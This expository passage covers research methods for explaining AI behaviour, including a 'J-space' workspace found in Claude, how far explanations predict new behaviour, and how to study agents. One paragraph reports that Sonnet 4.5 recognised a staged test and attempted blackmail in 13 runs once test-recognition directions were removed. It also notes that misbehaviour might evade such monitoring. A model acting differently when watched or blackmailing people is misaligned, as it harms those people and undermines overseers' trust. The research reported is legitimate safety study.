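The boldest prediction is that routine tasks should not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Results for eight passages followed this pattern. The word for the language appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task, so a probe would have detected the information each time without showing that the model used it differently.

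Removing the ten most active J-space directions at every token had a similarly selective effect. Removing them across the largest range of layers reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own output instead of holding them internally.

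The theory's weak point is the word "automatic". Gurnee and colleagues say that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the theory's prediction could never fail. They acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether a given task will need it. The Spanish experiment avoids this problem because continuing a text is plainly what language models are trained most to do. Someone would have to classify less obvious tasks as automatic or not before seeing the results.

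Researchers can also use the J-space to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. In a staged scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 a motive and an opportunity for blackmail, the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 after the researchers removed the directions for words like these. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, but probably not the main one, since it still did not attempt blackmail in 93% of runs. Gurnee and colleagues warn against relying on the J-space alone to monitor a model, because a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass it, and a concept with no single-token name might not show up clearly.

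### What a match with the theory would mean

Much of global workspace theory remains untested in Claude or doesn't apply to it. Claude has no obviously separate specialised processes. Information also passes through its layers in one direction for each token, whereas the brain's workspace depends on loops that sustain activity. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, add that the J-space is a set of directions in ordinary units, while their neuronal version of the theory predicts dedicated cells with long connections.

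Dehaene and Naccache consider "ignition" a more important test. Ignition is the sudden, all-or-none surge of brain activity that a stimulus sets off in people when it reaches awareness. To look for something similar, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input codes of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache say that ignition has yet to be fully demonstrated. A sharp choice between two alternatives is also weak support for the workspace theory, because a network could make one without having a workspace.

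The capacity of the J-space is hard to compare with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. About 25 directions are active at a time, but many belong to the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the workspace layers combined, and one or two in any single layer. Holding a concept in mind made mental arithmetic only moderately harder for Claude.

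Whether these results bear on consciousness depends on the theory one accepts. Gurnee and colleagues study "access consciousness", the availability of information for report and reasoning, and take no position on how it relates to subjective experience. Anthropic states that the results don't show whether Claude is conscious in the way people are or feels anything. On Dehaene and Naccache's theory, being conscious of something consists entirely in its entering the workspace. They call the J-space a landmark finding but urge caution in comparing Claude with people, since it lacks a body and an enduring memory of events, and its sense of self differs from ours. Their commentary isn't fully independent, because Anthropic invited it, their theory inspired the experiments, and the team added some analyses in response to their questions. Outsiders can't repeat the swaps on Claude, but Anthropic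 has released code for applying the method to open models.

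## Testing whether an explanation predicts new behaviour

Investigators build an explanation, such as a fitted learning rate or a workspace inside Claude, from a particular set of experiments, but people who rely on an AI system want to know what it will do in other situations. To test whether an explanation helps with this, investigators have to check its predictions against behaviour they didn't use to build it. Some of these predictions are much harder to get right than others.

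### From held-out trials to a later version

| New material | What a correct prediction shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out trials from the same experiment | The explanation describes a regularity, not just noise in the sample | It may hold only under these conditions |
| New settings of the same factors, such as longer runs or larger payouts | The formula has roughly the right shape | Another process may produce the same curve in this task |
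| A new task | The system seems to do something similar in different situations | It may be a quirk of this one network |
| Another model | The cause probably lies in something the models share, such as web text | One model may have learned from the other's output |
| A later version of the same model | The explanation survives a change in training | The next update may change the behaviour |

The order is rough, since a later version of a model may resemble its predecessor more than a competitor's model does. The later version still comes last because the investigator should ideally make the prediction before that version exists, and usually can't find out what the developer changed.

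Testing a model on held-out trials mainly detects overfitting. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) fitted a model called CORE to about 7 million choices people made in 137 psychology experiments. CORE combines a few established principles, such as forgetting and learning from prediction errors, and reads each session's transcript as a series of speech sounds. A variant that read word pieces, as language models do, fitted the training data better but predicted new sessions worse. The new sessions came from the same 137 experiments, so they don't show how well CORE would predict behaviour in a different kind of experiment.

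New settings are a harder test if they lie outside the original range. Suppose a system learns by the add-one rule, whose learning rate falls with each outcome, and an investigator studies it in runs of ten trials. A Rescorla-Wagner model with a constant learning rate of 0.16, the average over such a run, would make broadly similar predictions to the add-one rule. But by the 98th outcome the system's rate is 0.01, and the constant-rate model predicts a reaction 16 times too large. Testing the model on more runs of ten trials would not have exposed this error.

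A new task can distinguish between theories that more data from the old task could not. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) gives an example from research on human navigation. Someone who learns the route to a music school may notice a café just off the path and later go straight to it. One theory is that people store where each action tends to lead. It predicts quick decisions but can't explain how they find the café. Another theory is that people plan each route afresh, which explains how they find the café but predicts slow decisions.

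Earlier experiments used worlds with around 13 locations, where planning is so easy that it looks the same as retrieving a stored answer. In larger worlds, people both found nearby objects and acted quickly. Carvalho and colleagues therefore proposed that people rehearse possible detours in advance and store the results. The theory then predicted behaviour in an even larger world, where people could see only part of the world at a time.

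A fair test keeps the parameters fitted to the old task, because refitting them would adjust the model to the behaviour it is supposed to predict. A failed prediction does not always mean that the whole explanation is wrong, since a parameter's value may depend on the task as well as the system. For example, no single learning rate would have predicted how quickly mice learn in two different tasks. Mice need about 10,000 trials to reach 67% accuracy in a standard two-choice task, but Carvalho and Lampinen cite a study in which mice exploring a maze with 63 junctions learned an efficient path after finding the reward about ten times.

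Much of the most precise work on in-context learning used small networks that each learned a single kind of task. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* warns that solutions to toy problems are not necessarily the best ones at scale, and that a system that has to handle many tasks may solve each of them differently from a network trained on that task alone. A formula that fits small networks almost perfectly is therefore still a hypothesis about large ones.

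### Scoring against chance and a flexible predictor

A log-likelihood is hard to interpret by itself, because a low score can mean either that the explanation is poor or that the choices are largely random. Two reference points help. One is the score for guessing, which for 100 choices between two options is 100 × ln 0.5, or −69.3. The other is the score of a flexible predictor, such as a neural network trained on similar choices, which gives an idea of how much is predictable. The small model's share of the predictable gain is

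(small model − chance) / (flexible model − chance).

The next table gives an invented example. The small model keeps its parameters from the original task, while the flexible model trains on separate choices from each task.

| Log-likelihood of 100 choices | Original task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | −69.3 | −69.3 |
| Small model | −45 | −66 |
| Flexible model | −40 | −50 |
| Small model's share of the predictable gain | 83% | 17% |

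On the original task, the small model gains 24.3 points over chance out of a possible 29.3. On the changed task, it gains 3.3 out of 19.3. The system's choices are still fairly predictable on the changed task, but the small model misses most of the pattern. Without the flexible model for comparison, one might conclude that the system had started to choose almost at random.

The same calculation is useful when the investigator applies the small model to another AI system. Suppose the small model scores −60 with its old parameters and −46 after refitting, while the flexible model scores −41. The shares are 33% and 82%. The second system then seems to follow much the same rule with different parameter values, which is more informative than a pass or fail.

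The flexible predictor can fall short of the best possible prediction. Binz and Schulz compared CORE with a transformer of matched configuration and with Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on human choices. On held-out sessions, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 262,572 for CORE, 329,043 for the transformer and 389,151 for Centaur, although Centaur has about 100,000 times as many parameters as CORE. CORE beat the transformer in all 62 studies that supplied the experiments. If the transformer had served as the reference point, CORE would have captured more than 100% of the "predictable" gain, because a weak flexible predictor inflates a small model's share of that gain.

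For language models, investigators can often measure the ceiling directly. They can submit exactly the same prompt many times, or read the answer probabilities where these are available. If a system picks one option with a probability of 0.9 on every trial, no predictor can expect a better score over 100 choices than

100 × (0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = −32.5.

Nobody can do this with people, who remember the question.

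A model may also fit well overall but fail on the conditions that psychologists designed to decide between theories, as Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. For example, if 90 of 100 items are routine and ten distinguish the theories, a model that gets 95% of the routine items and 10% of the others right still scores 86.5%. An investigator should report the scores for the two groups separately.

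Another check is to have the small model generate its own choices and see whether known effects appear. CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects reported in the original studies, including all 11 on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgement. It was trained only on transcripts of experiments, so it lacked the general knowledge that many of the language tasks require. A missing effect doesn't always count against the model, because some of the effects CORE missed were significant in only 65–85% of the new samples that Binz and Schulz drew from the human data.

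### When a simplified network stops matching the original

Researchers who study a network's internals often replace it with a simplified version that is easier to understand, and assume that what they learn applies to the original. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* describes experiments that tested this assumption. One kind of simplification keeps only the directions along which the activations vary most, which researchers find using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Another changes the attention mechanism so that it takes information from a single token instead of the usual weighted mixture from many tokens.

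The simplified networks consistently matched the originals more closely on data like the training data than on tests of systematic generalisation, which require a network to apply what it has learned to new kinds of input. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs and the simplified version failed, but in other cases the simplified version did better.

Discarding weak patterns can cause the first kind of mismatch. Suppose a network uses a weak signal that affects the answer for only 1 in 100 familiar inputs. A simplified version without that signal agrees with the original on 99% of those inputs. If the signal affects the answer for half of the new inputs, agreement on them falls to 50%.

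Simplified attention can cause the second kind. Suppose the relevant token has an attention score 5 points higher than every other token. Ordinary attention gives each token a weight proportional to exp(score), so in a text of ten tokens the relevant one gets 94% of the weight. In a text of 1,000 tokens it gets only 13%, and the other tokens may outweigh its effect on the output. The simplified version gives it 100% in both cases. A researcher who studied only the simplified network would wrongly expect the original to work on long texts.

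Neither mismatch would show up on short, familiar inputs, so researchers need to run both networks on the kinds of input the explanation is supposed to cover. The same precaution applies to a cognitive model fitted to a system's choices, because it simplifies the system even more drastically.

### Why a good fit does not identify one process

Different processes can carry out the same function, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Two correct sorting programs always give the same answer, even if one compares every pair of items and the other sorts small groups and merges them. Testing their answers therefore cannot tell them apart, but counting their comparisons can, because for 100 items the first makes 4,950 and the second at most 573.

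Shah and colleagues warn that a language model's written reasoning can misrepresent what led to its answer, so counting reasoning tokens may not give the same kind of evidence. A model may even reach its answer before it writes any reasoning. They recommend using several measures, since a wrong explanation is less likely to fit all of them.

*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) examines how psychologists use surprisal to predict how long people take to read each word. A word's surprisal is its negative log probability given the words before it, the same quantity as the training penalty for a token. Psychologists often treat the probabilities from different language models as interchangeable. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues tested small versions of GPT-2 and Pythia on about 3,000 sentences with the last word missing. The two networks' final probabilities for the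 words people had suggested as endings correlated at 0.92.

The researchers then passed the activations of earlier layers through each network's output step, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. The probabilities of people's words rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia but changed sharply at the last layer in GPT-2. On a second set of texts, the top guesses from Pythia's early layers were mostly strings of brackets and other symbols, while GPT-2's were largely real words from the start.

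Some of this difference may come from the lens. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to write predictions out, whereas Pythia uses separate tables. Pythia's early layers may therefore contain information about words in a form that its output step can't decode. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues attribute the strings of symbols to this design. Their experiments show that networks with matching outputs can have very different intermediate states, but they are weaker evidence that the two networks follow different procedures. Interchange interventions would test that better.

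They also report an error in a collection of reading times cited in more than 120 papers. The original release had shifted the times by one position, so researchers were matching each word's surprisal with its neighbour's reading time. Surprisal still predicted these times well, perhaps partly because difficulty with one word often slows people down on the next. Even so, a theory about effort at a particular word should have done noticeably worse on the wrong word, and nobody seems to have worried that it didn't.

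Harder tasks can rule out some candidate explanations. Carvalho and Lampinen cite work by Collins (2024) on a task in which people learn the right response to each of several pictures. Reinforcement learning makes the same predictions as simple association combined with working memory when there are two or three pictures, but the predictions differ with a handful, because working memory starts to reach its limit. But no behavioural test can separate two processes that would give the same answers in every situation. If the choice between them matters, the investigator has to look at effort or at the network's internals.

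### The dispute over treating AI systems as minds

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest warn psychologists against several traps. One is treating AI systems as minds, according to *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University summary with comments from both of them. Van Rooij calls such systems decoys at best, impressive enough to fool people but no substitute for human thought. The argument goes back to *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, in which van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer a formal proof that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources required grow too fast for anyone to supply. But such a proof covers a general class of problems, and some problems in that class may still be easy.

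Van Rooij and Guest mainly address psychologists who would replace human participants, or their own theoretical work, with AI. They don't want psychology and AI to separate, and they recommend, for example, studying the scope and limits of computational models of human cognition. Studying a language model to understand that model is different from what they criticise.

*How cognitive science can contribute to AI* contains a good answer to anyone who extends the criticism to this work, although it was not a response to their paper. It argues that cognitive science helps mostly through its techniques, and much less through its findings about people. Anderson's six steps for rational analysis, for instance, require only that a task has shaped the system's behaviour, not that the system understands or feels anything.

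This answer applies better to the equations than to the names of their parameters, which can mislead, as they did in the bandit studies. A language model with the same fitted "optimism" as a person may not behave optimistically in other settings. Researchers who use the word need to test whether it does, or say that they mean only the fitted number.

Guest's other objection is harder to set aside. She compares AI systems that predict people's behaviour to tide tables, which sailors used long before anyone understood the tides. The comparison also applies to a small model that predicts what an AI system will choose. A tide table does extremely well on held-out days at its own harbour, but it is nearly useless for a harbour without records, and nobody can use it to work out what would happen if the Moon were closer. A theory based on gravity can predict the effect of a closer Moon and, with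 a map of the coast, can help with the new harbour. This is a good reason to value predictions for new tasks and after interventions much more than another few hundred held-out trials.

### Current models and agents on long tasks

Researchers have applied these methods to recent commercial systems. Sun and colleagues gave their shopping problems to GPT-5.4 and other models, and Potash gave coherence questions to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each problem or question required a single answer. An agent that spends hours writing software or searching the web is much harder to study, and the more demanding tests are difficult in practice even for single answers.

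If a model's weights are closed, an investigator can study only its behaviour. If the company also withholds answer probabilities, the investigator has to estimate them by sampling. A hundred samples of one prompt give an estimate of a probability near 0.9 with a standard error of 3 percentage points. At 100 samples per prompt, measuring the ceiling for 100 prompts takes 10,000 answers.

Because the training data are unknown, a task that is new to the investigator may be familiar to the system. Carvalho and Lampinen ask for test items that neither the model nor the people under study have encountered. The equivalent here is an item new to both the small model and the AI system. Writing problems after the system's release helps, provided that the system can't look them up online. Published problems may end up in the next version's training data, so comparing versions requires new problems,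 given to both the old and new versions.

Frequent updates make that comparison hard, because a company may withdraw the old version before anyone has tested the new one. Companies can also change the hidden instructions they add to a user's prompt, which could shift a fitted parameter even though the weights are the same. Investigators should therefore record the exact version and date, and write down their prediction for the next version before its release. A prediction such as "the preference for common answers will shrink but remain" is usable, but it would be much better if it gave a range for the size of the remaining preference.

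A small model that predicts single actions well will still rarely predict a long sequence exactly. If it gets each action right 95% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of getting 100 in a row right is 0.6%. The investigator can instead have it predict each action from what the agent actually did up to that point. As with bandits, a model that always predicts that the agent will repeat itself can do well on this test, so the small model should also generate a sequence of its own, with each action based on its own earlier ones. The investigator can then compare, for example, how often the model and the agent abandon an approach.

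Chance performance is also harder to define for an agent, because it can write any command. The investigator has to sort actions into categories, such as editing a file or running a test, and the choice of categories affects the score. Over 100 actions, guessing uniformly at random gives a log-likelihood of −69.3 with two categories and −207.9 with eight, so scores from studies with different categories are not comparable. A thousand actions from ten runs also amount to far fewer than a thousand independent observations, because actions within a run are correlated, as are repeated answers to the same question.

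An investigator can make a long task manageable by turning it into many short experiments. The investigator saves the agent's full record and the state of its files at one point, changes a single item, such as whether the last test passed, and runs many continuations from both the original and the changed version. A small model can then predict how the change will affect the next few actions. This works for a programming task on an isolated computer, where the investigator can restore every file. It is much harder when the agent has sent emails or used live websites, because nobody can return those to their earlier state.
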